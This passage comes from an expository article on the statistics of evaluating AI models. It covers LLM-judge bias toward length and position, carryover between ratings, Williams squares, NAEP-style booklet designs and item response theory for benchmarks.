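Their prediction that a second judge would make conclusions more accurate was right, but only because the second judge filtered out most of GPT-6 Luna's mistakes. Luna and Haiku reached the same conclusion on only eight of the 23 pairs, and matched the voters on seven of those. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one both got wrong, so using both added nothing. Without human votes, an evaluator could not have told which situation applied.

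More verdicts from the same judge did not solve the problem either. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs where the human win rate was at least ten percentage points from 50%. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favorite on 22 of these pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to do so on 16 of them with up to 100 verdicts per pair. One would expect this if a judge has lasting preferences among models.

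Random disagreement at the same rate could have produced any of the five tau values, so the rankings alone could not show whether the disagreement was random. The results by developer show that it was not. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than the voters did, while Haiku, itself an Anthropic model, scored them 0.104 lower. CyclicJudge's data also contained large interactions of this kind.

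The size of the effect depends heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though they say the reason was practical. The 2025 voters are also a fallible standard. The two larger Claude judges agreed with them less than Haiku did, but the larger models may be worse judges, or they may use different criteria, for example by weighing correctness more heavily than presentation.

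### Error or preference

If a rater's preference for a model disappears on new items, it was random error. If it persists, the next step is to check whether anything other than the raters' opinions could settle the disagreement. For example, a rater who keeps preferring code that doesn't run is making a mistake. Bradley's two pork tasters, who preferred meat from pigs fed different diets, were not mistaken, and averaging their preferences described neither person's taste.

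Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found signs of real differences in preference between demographic groups. They asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to hold the same conversation with two models at once and choose the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Some of these differences in rank may be noise, since many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants.

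Other studies suggest that the differences depend on the task. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, found no significant difference in how raters of different ages or genders ranked the models. Participants in Australia and Britain tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat and those in the United States tended to prefer OpenAI's o3, but most models scored similarly in every country. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose between responses that expressed opposing values, and preferences varied substantially within each country. Such disagreement would affect a ranking of models only if the models expressed different values.

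Disagreement about individual outputs can also cancel when the evaluator averages over many items. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert and crowdworker judgments of the same outputs from six models. On items where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time, yet both groups' judgments produced the same ranking. Jha attributes this partly to luck and to large gaps between some models. Switching from one group to the other typically changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the switch would have an 86 percent chance of changing at least one model's rank.

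LLM judges are not a neutral way to settle such disagreements. All three that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about four to seven percentage points. A panel of LLM judges is also a poor substitute for a varied group of people. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested how well a panel of 32 could reproduce the range of human answers to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did about as well as two to four randomly chosen human answers per question. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help.

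Whether to remove disagreement or measure it depends on the purpose of the evaluation. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) distinguish studies that need the signal raters share from studies of how raters differ. They recommend asking whether an LLM can replace a human rater only when agreement between humans is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of their data sets on preferences between generated outputs fell below that level. Weighting raters by reliability is risky when agreement is this low, because it also reduces the influence of people with unusual tastes.

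"The better model" may therefore mean the model that a particular panel prefers, in which case the evaluator can treat the raters as fixed and leave the interaction out of the error term. In an example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treating three LLM judges as fixed raises the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to claims about those three judges' ratings. A claim about people in general needs a sample of raters from that population and an error term that includes the interaction.

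Even when the population is clear, scores and votes can give different winners. Suppose 60 percent of users score model A one point above model B, and the other 40 percent score B two points above A. A wins 60 percent of the votes, but B's average score is 0.2 points higher. More data cannot resolve this, because the evaluator has to decide whether strength of preference should count.

If the evaluator expects groups of raters to differ, each group should have its own balanced plan. With seven models, seven younger raters could carry out one copy of the seven-block plan and seven older raters another. The evaluator could then report a ranking for each age group, or combine the two in proportion to the number of users in each. If the evaluator assigned blocks without regard to age, the three people who read model A might all be young, and A's score would depend only on younger raters' taste.

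## When judgments depend on length, order and earlier ratings

If all the raters prefer longer answers, the model that writes the longest ones gains an advantage over every opponent, and comparing every pair equally often does not reduce that advantage. A balanced design also does not prevent one judgment from influencing the next.

### A preference for longer answers

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people to write prompts and pick the best of four models' responses. A response's odds of winning were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters. Two of the models, which the researchers had fine-tuned on people's preferences, averaged about 355 characters per first response, compared with 306 for the original model. At that rate, the extra length alone would raise their odds by about 25 percent. Their measured advantages over the original were 46 and 31 percent.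 When the researchers adjusted for length, the model with the 46 percent advantage kept a significant lead, while the other model's lead shrank much more.

Adjusting for length is fair only if the extra text had no value. Longer responses also tended to be more specific, which users liked, so the adjustment may have removed real differences in quality.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot settle this question. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who weight judges by reliability.) They add two terms to the Bradley–Terry model. When a judge sees answer a first and answer b second, the log-odds of preferring a are

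θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality and x is the value of a fixed feature, such as 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge gives a bonus of c for that feature and κ for coming first.

Suppose a judge with no position bias compares a terse answer A with an elaborate answer B many times and prefers B 62 percent of the time. At least three explanations fit this result equally well.

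| Explanation | Quality of A | Quality of B | Bonus for elaboration (c) | B's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better and the judge is fair | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A is better and the judge is biased | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A is much better and the judge is very biased | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Comparing A and B with more answers does not help. Take any set of qualities and any c, add δx to every θ, and subtract δ from c. The δ terms cancel in every comparison:

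(θₐ + δxₐ) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(xₐ − x_b) = θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b)

Every probability stays the same, so the comparisons determine only an answer's apparent quality, θ + cx. Position bias, however, can be estimated because the same two answers can appear in both orders. If A wins 70 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0, and the position bias κ is half the difference, or 0.42.

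Xu and colleagues confirmed the result on 48 sets of answers with real LLM judges. They tried a range of values for c, refitted all the qualities each time, and measured how well the statistical model fitted the verdicts. The fit was the same to four decimal places for every value, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest set. This follows from the algebra, which applies equally to human raters. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying problem is familiar in psychometrics.

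In a benchmark, each AI model writes many answers of different lengths. An evaluator who assumes a single strength per model can then estimate c from the variation within each model's answers. But this assumption is also untested. A model may write longer answers on items it handles better, and the estimate would then mix the judge's preference for length with real differences in quality.

### When a correction helps and when it hurts

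Software can still estimate c if the analyst adds a prior, a starting assumption that c and the qualities are probably not far from zero. The estimate is proportional to the covariance between apparent quality and the feature. In effect, the method treats any apparent quality that is correlated with elaboration as bias. This works if elaborate answers are no better than terse ones on average, but if they are better, the method removes real quality.

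Xu and colleagues tested both cases. For the first, they combined true and false statements about the Moon into sets of 30 short texts, then added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to about half of them, regardless of quality. The table shows what share of the truly best answers each ranking put at the top.

| Test | Does length go with quality? | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
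| Moon texts, judged by Llama 3.1 8B | No, by design | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| SummEval, summaries scored by people | Yes | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar, answers ranked by GPT-4 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The Nectar result is ambiguous because the standard is GPT-4's ranking, and GPT-4 itself ranks more detailed responses higher. The correction may look harmful there only because it removes a bias that is also present in the standard.

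Five inexpensive judges gained 0.20 to 0.32 on the Moon texts, but only two of them judged enough sets for a significance test. Most frontier judges already found all five best texts, so there was nothing to correct. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse texts, fell from 0.93 to 0.87.

In simulations, the correction began to make results worse when the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. The threshold was lowest when the judge's bias was weak or there were only 15 answers to rank. These thresholds can't be applied to a new benchmark, because measuring the correlation requires knowing the true quality.

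### Trusted labels and paired renderings

One remedy is to collect a few comparisons from a trusted source, such as careful human raters. The evaluator applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. Xu and colleagues simulated this check 6,000 times on data where the correction would do harm. With five comparisons, the check wrongly allowed the correction twice, and with ten or more it never did. Since the data came from only 60 sets of answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent of sets.

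The check is conservative, so it often rejects corrections that would help. It accepted a useful correction 34 percent of the time with ten labels and 59 percent with 40. Forty labels from a strong LLM judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole evaluation of 30 answers. One check can cover many later evaluations of the same kind, as long as the relation between length and quality stays the same. The labels are useful only if their source doesn't share the bias, which is a reason to prefer people who have time to check the content.

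The other remedy is to have the judge compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, in both orders. Both versions have the same θ, which cancels, so the log-odds of preferring the elaborate version depend only on c and κ. If the elaborate version wins 73 percent of the time, averaged over both orders, and position has no effect, c is about 1. In the earlier example, the second explanation is then correct, and A is better than B.

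Xu and colleagues analyzed the same verdicts twice, once with a separate quality for each version and once with a shared quality for each pair. The table shows how much the log-likelihood, measured in nats, changed as c moved up to one unit either side of its estimate. A drop of about 1.9 nats rules out a value of c at the 5 percent level.

| Pieces of content, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
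|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate qualities | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shared quality | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

An evaluator can add such pairs to any comparison plan as a small side study. If c is 1, estimating it with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 130 comparisons between paired versions.

It is hard to write two versions that differ only in style. Xu and colleagues could do so because they wrote the padding themselves. Shortening a real answer may remove a useful caution or example, and the judge's preference for the long version would then be partly justified. The kind of padding also matters. GPT-4o mini chose the elaborate version of equally good texts every time, but it marked down texts padded with obvious filler. Kirk and colleagues found that people also reward flattery and friendliness, and each such feature would need its own paired versions.

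### Choosing comparisons near the cutoff

Adaptive allocation does not solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues designed a rule for finding the best k answers, which multiplies three quantities for each possible comparison:

- how evenly matched the two answers seem to be
- how uncertain the gap between them is
- how uncertain it is whether each belongs in the top k

The rule picks the comparison with the highest product. With Llama as the judge, 120 comparisons of the Moon texts and the correction for elaboration, it raised the share of top-five texts found to 0.82, from 0.61 when comparisons were spread evenly. Without the correction, the share rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, because the rule focused comparisons on the top of the wrong ranking.

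The rule also beat two standard adaptive methods, Thompson sampling and LUCB, which scored 0.72 and 0.67 with Llama. But its lead over them was statistically significant only when each judge gave one fixed verdict per ordered pair. When the judge could answer differently each time, the rule still usually beat an even spread. Judges accessed through a company's interface often vary in their answers, so an evaluator has little reason to prefer the new rule to the standard methods.

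### How one rating affects the next

A second kind of bias arises when a judge rates several outputs in one session. Li and Ding studied this in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* by asking three LLM judges to accept or reject 30 research proposals. Every judge went through the full set 200 times, for a total of 6,000 ratings each. Each pass, or batch, used a single prompt and reshuffled the proposals.

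Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that came right after an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this gap could arise even if the previous decision had no influence, because the 29 proposals other than a weak one are slightly better on average. But the effect remained when Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality and each batch's strictness. In that model, a proposal with a 50 percent chance of acceptance after a rejection would have only a 37 percent chance after an acceptance.

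GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency, and Claude's ratings depended on the previous three. Claude was also much more likely to accept whichever proposal came first. For six equally good proposals, the model fitted to its ratings implies acceptance rates of 91 percent for the first, 42 percent for the second, and 51 to 54 percent for the rest.

These results cover only LLM judges on a single task. With an LLM judge, unlike a human rater, the evaluator can remove the influence of earlier ratings by starting a new session for every output. This costs more because the instructions have to be repeated each time, and it prevents the judge from comparing each output with the others.

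### Williams squares

A Youden square balances positions, but that is not enough to deal with such carryover. Suppose four raters read four models in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each model appears once in each position, but B comes right after A three times and never right after C or D. If A is so good that whatever follows it loses a point, B's average falls by 0.75 points, while C and D lose nothing.

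A Williams square avoids this by making every model follow every other model equally often.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Rater 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Rater 4 | D | A | C | B |

Now B, C and D each come right after A once. Each loses 0.25 points on average, so the comparisons among them are fair. A never follows itself, so its lead over the others is still 0.25 points too large. This error shrinks as the number of models grows, and an analysis with a term for the preceding model can remove it.

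Most plans that balance position do not also balance how often each treatment immediately follows each other treatment. Williams squares balance both, but *Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016) counts only six among the 24 Latin squares for four treatments. According to *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017), Williams showed that one square is enough for an even number of treatments, while an odd number needs two. Seven models would therefore need 14 raters, each reading all seven.

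Presentation order can be balanced even when each rater reads output from only three models. For seven models, A to G, one plan starts with the orders ABE, ACB and AEC. Repeatedly moving every letter one place along the alphabet, with G returning to A, turns each starting order into a set of seven. The resulting 21 sessions form a balanced incomplete block design in which every pair of models shares three sessions. Every model also appears three times in each position and comes right after every other model once. This plan needs three times as many judgments as the basic seven-block plan.

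All these plans balance only the immediately preceding output. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024), a review of medical studies in which each patient receives several treatments in turn, notes that carryover can last longer than one step or depend on which treatment comes next. Williams also found designs that balance all the earlier treatments when the total number of treatments is a prime or a power of a prime, but such a design would need 42 full sessions for seven models.

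The benefit over random shuffling is modest. Li and Ding simulated judges with the tendencies they had measured and counted how often the best of six items ranked first. The table gives the results for the Claude-based judge, whose ratings depended most on position.

| Batches | Shuffled, simple averages | Williams, simple averages | Shuffled, fitted statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% | 49.6% |
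| 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% | 50.9% |

The Williams square gained between 1.2 and 3.1 percentage points, but it gained nothing with the Gemini-based judge, whose acceptance rate hardly varied with position. The gain also shrinks as batches grow, because most of the unevenness is in the first position. Fitting a statistical model to shuffled batches did about as well as the square, and using both added little. A Williams square is worth using to compare a handful of models by simple averages, since it takes no more ratings than shuffling. An evaluator who plans to fit a statistical model can just shuffle.

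### Why averages can mislead when comparing groups

Averaging accept-or-reject ratings over groups of outputs raises a problem that neither shuffling nor a Williams square fixes. Comparing two AI models on a benchmark is one such case, because each model contributes a group of answers.

Suppose all of model B's answers have log-odds of acceptance of −1, while half of model A's have −3 and half have +1, so both models average −1. A more lenient judge raises the log-odds of every answer by 2. The acceptance rates are as follows.

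| Judge | Model A (uneven) | Model B (steady) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 39% | 27% |
| Lenient | 61% | 73% |

The strict judge makes A look better and the lenient judge makes B look better, although A and B have the same average quality in log-odds under both judges. Collecting more ratings from either judge only makes the difference look more certain.

Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but different spreads. The more variable group ranked higher on simple averages 83 percent of the time with 30 batches and 98 percent of the time with 150. The false positive rate at the 5 percent level rose from 18 to 55 percent. A fitted statistical model kept this rate near 5 percent once there were enough batches. Under a Williams square, the more variable group still ranked higher on simple averages 98 percent of the time.

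Whether this counts as an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average log-odds. If the judge applies the standard that users need answers to meet, the acceptance rate is the right measure and the strict judge's preference for A is correct. Reporting that preference as a general difference in quality is misleading, because a different standard could reverse it.

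Li and Ding also tried both analyses on real output from two statistical methods for finding related terms. Human evaluation in an earlier study had favored one of the methods. With simple averages, GPT-5.4-mini's judgments matched that result, Claude's showed no significant difference, and Gemini's significantly favored the other method. With the fitted model, GPT's and Claude's judgments matched the earlier result and Gemini's were inconclusive. The earlier study is not a fully independent standard, since it introduced the favored method and Li was one of its authors.

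### Order and fatigue in human raters

People's decisions also depend on their previous ones. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike right after calling one, for pitches in the same location. Li and Ding's LLM judges showed a tendency in the same direction. In an experiment with loan officers, stronger rewards for accuracy weakened this tendency, which suggests that how evaluators are paid may matter as well as the order.

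*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found evidence across three data sets that a poor item could raise or lower the score human annotators gave the next one. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

Position seems to affect people less than it affects LLM judges when they compare outputs side by side. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people ranked the model in the first screen position highest 24 percent of the time, and those in the second, third and fourth positions 23, 24 and 29 percent. GPT-4o, playing the same users and ranking the same conversations, ranked the first model highest 34 percent of the time and the last 15 percent. LLM judges differ in which position they favor. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge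 Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second of two responses almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 percent of the time.

The evidence on fatigue is more limited. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 people labeled batches of 50 tweets. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the last tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Fatigue or boredom could explain this, but so could chance differences between early and late tweets, because each tweet appeared in the same position for everyone who saw it.

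*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators over seven batches and looked for a more specific sign of inattention, long runs of the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. The trend was clear for only two of the three annotators. Raters do not always notice fatigue or think it matters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), four of seven people who rated stories reported no fatigue, and only one of the other three was sure it would have changed their ratings.

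Even a small drift can distort a comparison if a rater reads all of one model's outputs before starting on another's. If the first 25 tweets in Beck and colleagues' batches had come from one model and the last 25 from another, the drift alone would have made the first model look more offensive by about two percentage points. Mixing the models throughout each session spreads the drift evenly over them.

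## Giving each model only part of a benchmark

Besides limiting how much time raters spend, an evaluator can give each model only part of the benchmark and estimate how it would have done on the whole. Educational testers have given students incomplete tests for decades, often using balanced incomplete block designs. But they test thousands of students, whereas an AI evaluator may have only ten models.

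### When items need rationing

Giving each model only part of a benchmark is rarely necessary when answers are short and scoring is automatic. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, and 169 of the models gave complete responses on all eight.

Benchmarks with long tasks take more time and computation to run in full. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The average run took 88.9 minutes and 9.8 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). At that rate, one pass through the benchmark takes about 68 hours of running time and 450 million tokens per model. Expert grading can be just as slow. If a lawyer needs half an hour per memo, grading 200 memos from each of 20 models takes 2,000 hours.

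Evaluators can also shorten runs instead of skipping whole tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent's run once its behavior so far makes the outcome predictable. In a test with 16 agents, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.991 with the full ranking, which is what swapping three pairs of adjacent agents would produce. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends running new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents passed. This cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent and largely preserved the rankings. It predicted absolute scores less well, especially when the new agents used different supporting software.

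### Five item groups in ten booklets

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students in mathematics, reading and other subjects. It has far more items than one student can answer in a session of about an hour and a half, so it uses matrix sampling, which gives different samples of items to different samples of students. According to Gonzalez and Rutkowski's *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, the psychometrician Frederic Lord suggested balanced incomplete block designs for this purpose in 1965, and NAEP adopted one in its 1983–84 assessment.

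NAEP's staff sort the items into groups and give each student a booklet containing a few groups. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, gives this plan for five groups, A to E, in *Example of a BIB Design*.

| Booklet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A | B | C | D | E | A | B | C | D | E |
| Second group | B | C | D | E | A | C | D | E | A | B |

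In booklets 1 to 5, each group comes before the group with the next letter, and in booklets 6 to 10, before the group two letters on. Each group therefore comes first twice and second twice, and each of the ten possible pairs appears in exactly one booklet. In the usual notation, v = 5, b = 10, k = 2, r = 4 and λ = 1. These values satisfy the counting rules, since 5 × 4 = 10 × 2 and 4 × 1 = 1 × 4.

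The staff hand out the booklets in rotation, so that each booklet goes to an equivalent tenth of the students. NCES's *Student Booklet Spiral Design* defines a spiral as the smallest set of booklets that achieves the intended distribution. Most NAEP assessments have been digital since 2017, but the on-screen forms follow the same kinds of plan.

Balancing positions matters because students may tire or run out of time before they reach the second group. Fixed groups also keep each item in the same context, which can affect how hard it is, as NAEP's staff found when they investigated an anomaly in the 1986 reading results.

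### Thirteen groups in 26 booklets

A US survey of adult literacy used a larger plan, which NCES's *Sample Block Design* prints in full. It arranges 13 item groups into 26 booklets of three groups each. Each group appears in six booklets, and each pair of groups appears together in exactly one. The plan satisfies both counting rules (13 × 6 = 26 × 3 and 6 × 2 = 1 × 12) and Fisher's inequality (26 booklets ≥ 13 groups).

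Group 1, for example, appears in six booklets, with groups 2 and 13, 10 and 11, 4 and 5, 3 and 8, 6 and 7, and 9 and 12, so it shares a booklet with each of the other 12 groups once. It comes first in two booklets, in the middle of two and last in two. Each adult answered only three of the 13 groups, less than a quarter of the material.

### Why some booklets are only partially balanced

If each booklet holds two of eight groups, covering every possible pair takes 28 booklets. NCES's *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design* uses 16. Groups A to D cover one content area and groups E to H cover another. Twelve booklets cover all the pairs within the two areas, and the other four link the areas by pairing A with F, B with E, C with G, and D with H.

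Test designers pair groups to learn how performance on one relates to performance on another. If no student takes both A and C, nobody can directly calculate the correlation between them. NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design* says these correlations improve the analyses that put the results on a scale. Each NAEP student answers questions from only one subject, so pairs from different subjects aren't needed. Within a subject, some pairs matter more than others.

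A quarter of the sample answers each item whether there are 16 booklets or 28. With 16, each booklet goes to a sixteenth of the sample instead of a twenty-eighth, so 75 percent more students answer each remaining pair. This makes the correlations within each content area more precise, but the correlations between most groups in different areas are lost.

Some test designs are even less balanced. The mathematics part of TIMSS 2007, an international study, had 215 items in 14 groups, and each student took a booklet containing two of the groups. Each group appeared in only two booklets, so at most 14 of the 91 possible pairs of groups appeared together.

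### Item groups take the place of models

NAEP calls its item groups "blocks", but in design theory the item groups are the treatments and the booklets are the blocks. The plan balances pairs of item groups, but not necessarily pairs of test takers.

Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten AI models a different booklet from the five-group plan. The models that take AB and BC share group B, but the models that take AB and CD have no group in common. Of the 45 pairs of models, 30 share one item group and 15 share none. In the literacy survey's plan, two people with different booklets would have no items in common 40 percent of the time.

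Plans with as many booklets as item groups avoid this. One is the seven-model plan from earlier, with seven item groups in place of the models and seven booklets in place of the raters. According to Gonzalez and Rutkowski, its first use in educational testing was in NAEP. Any two of its booklets share exactly one item group, so if seven models take one booklet each, every pair of models shares one group, and the plan balances models and item groups at once. With other numbers, the evaluator has to choose which to balance. For comparing models, it makes more sense to treat the models as treatments and the batches of items as blocks.

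Balancing item positions is also usually unnecessary, because a model that answers each item in a separate session doesn't get tired and can't be influenced by the previous item.

### From populations to single models

NAEP reports results only for groups of students, but an AI leaderboard has to score each model. The table shows how many test takers the five-group plan provides in each case.

| | 10,000 students | 10 models |
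|---|---|---|
| Take a given booklet | 1,000 | 1 |
| Take a given item group | 4,000 | 4 |
| Take a given pair of item groups | 1,000 | 1 |

Estimating a correlation between two item groups takes more than one model, so balancing pairs of item groups across ten models loses most of the purpose it has in NAEP.

Individual scores are also much less precise than group averages. Gonzalez and Rutkowski simulated 4,000 students, whose abilities had a standard deviation of about one, and a pool of 56 items. The estimated group average was within 0.03 of the true value whether each student answered eight items or all 56. But the correlation between students' estimated and true abilities was 0.87 with eight items, 0.95 with 24 and 0.97 with 56. Near the middle of the scale, the standard error of a student's estimated ability was 0.4 to 0.5 with eight items and about 0.18 with 56.

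The estimates also pulled uncertain scores toward the average. The true gap between two groups of students was 1.39, but the estimated gap was only 1.10 when each student answered eight items. NAEP deals with this by using a statistical model of the population that also accounts for students' backgrounds. On an AI leaderboard that used similar estimates, a strong model that answered few items would look closer to average than an equally strong one that answered many.

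For an expensive benchmark with few tasks, the loss of precision can outweigh the saving. Suppose an agent runs 18 of 45 tasks, chosen at random from the kinds of task the evaluator cares about, and passes half. Its pass rate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 7 if it ran all 45. Partial credit for unfinished tasks, as in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, can provide more information per run.

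### Linking models through shared items

Two models that take different booklets may get different scores only because one booklet is harder. Item response theory separates the two effects by estimating the models' abilities and the items' properties together. In its common two-parameter form,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50 percent chance of passing. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. If a is 1 for every item, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the item as the model's opponent.

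Suppose item groups A, B and C have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and every a is 1. Model X has an ability of 0 and takes A and B. Model Y has an ability of 0.5 and takes B and C. Their expected scores are as follows.

| Model | Group A (easy) | Group B | Group C (hard) | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 50% | – | 62% |
| Y | – | 62% | 38% | 50% |

X has the higher average, although Y is the better model. On the shared group, Y leads by 62 to 50 percent, which gives the correct gap of 0.5 in log-odds. If no other model takes A or C, the results on those groups add nothing to the comparison, because X's 73 percent on A could mean that X is strong or that A is easy. Once other models take A along with other groups, their results help show how hard A is, and X's score on it becomes informative. Models that share no items can be compared through a chain of such links, as in any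 connected design.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this problem with eight security products and six types of attack. One weak product faced only easy attacks, while a strong one faced mostly hard ones. The ranking by raw averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while the ranking by item response theory matched it exactly. This was a favorable test, because each product had 500 trials against each type of attack it faced, and Kang generated the results with the same formula that the analysis used. Kang also ensured that every item had results from at least three systems.

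A booklet plan lets the evaluator choose which results will be missing. Other gaps can depend on the answer the model would have given. For example, if a model refuses the items it would be most likely to get wrong, its score on the rest will be too high. Even random gaps reduce precision, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that estimates got worse as more results went missing.

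### Linking benchmark versions

Shared items can also link one year's test to the next. In Gonzalez and Rutkowski's scheme for the seven-group plan, the testers publish one booklet each year and replace its three groups with new ones, so consecutive years share the other four groups. After the fourth year's release, none of the original items remain in use. Evaluators could renew an AI benchmark in the same way, since models may train on items once they are public.

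When two versions of a benchmark share no items, linking their scores depends on models that took both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined six models with scores on both MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gap of one between models in log-odds on MMLU corresponded to a gap of 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.16. Detecting a 10 percent departure from equal gaps would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, even under favorable assumptions.

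The shared models also have to take both tests under comparable conditions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combined MMLU results from two leaderboards. The first had 6,465 models of its own, the second had 57, and 22 models appeared on both. These 22 tended to get higher ability estimates from the second leaderboard's results, and much of the difference seems to come from scoring. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 60 percent, its score is 0.6 in the first leaderboard's data and 1, a correct answer, in the second's. An evaluator who treated the two sets of results as interchangeable would overrate models that appeared only on the second.

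Often only average scores are public. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale using whole-benchmark averages, which makes many more benchmarks usable. But with this method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the answers would be the same.

### When few models take each item

NAEP's guidelines typically require at least 2,000 students per item. If ten models are tested under the five-group plan, only four answer each item. If each has an 80 percent chance of passing, all four pass 41 percent of the time, and the item then doesn't show which is best. If the two strongest pass and the two weakest fail, the item's estimated discrimination can grow without limit, because a steeper curve always fits better.

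The problem remains with many more models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and selected the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, those items' estimated discrimination in the second half was only 28 percent of what it had been in the first, because much of the original estimate was due to chance. Adding prior assumptions that favored moderate values raised the figure to 68 percent.

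In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. The abilities of real AI models may well not be normally distributed, since models from the same family tend to cluster.

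In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item estimates was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many models. The error in the ability estimates fell in the same way with the number of items. Asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase the number of models.

Recording the probability a model gives to the correct option can help, because it contains more information than whether the answer was right or wrong. When 100 models had been scored without probabilities, adding 50 models with them improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 without them. However, some companies do not reveal these probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering may not have a usable one.

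With only a handful of models, an evaluator may do better to assume that every item has the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected this assumption on all eight benchmarks, but a slightly wrong assumption can do less harm than hundreds of badly estimated parameters.

### Estimating a full score from part of the items

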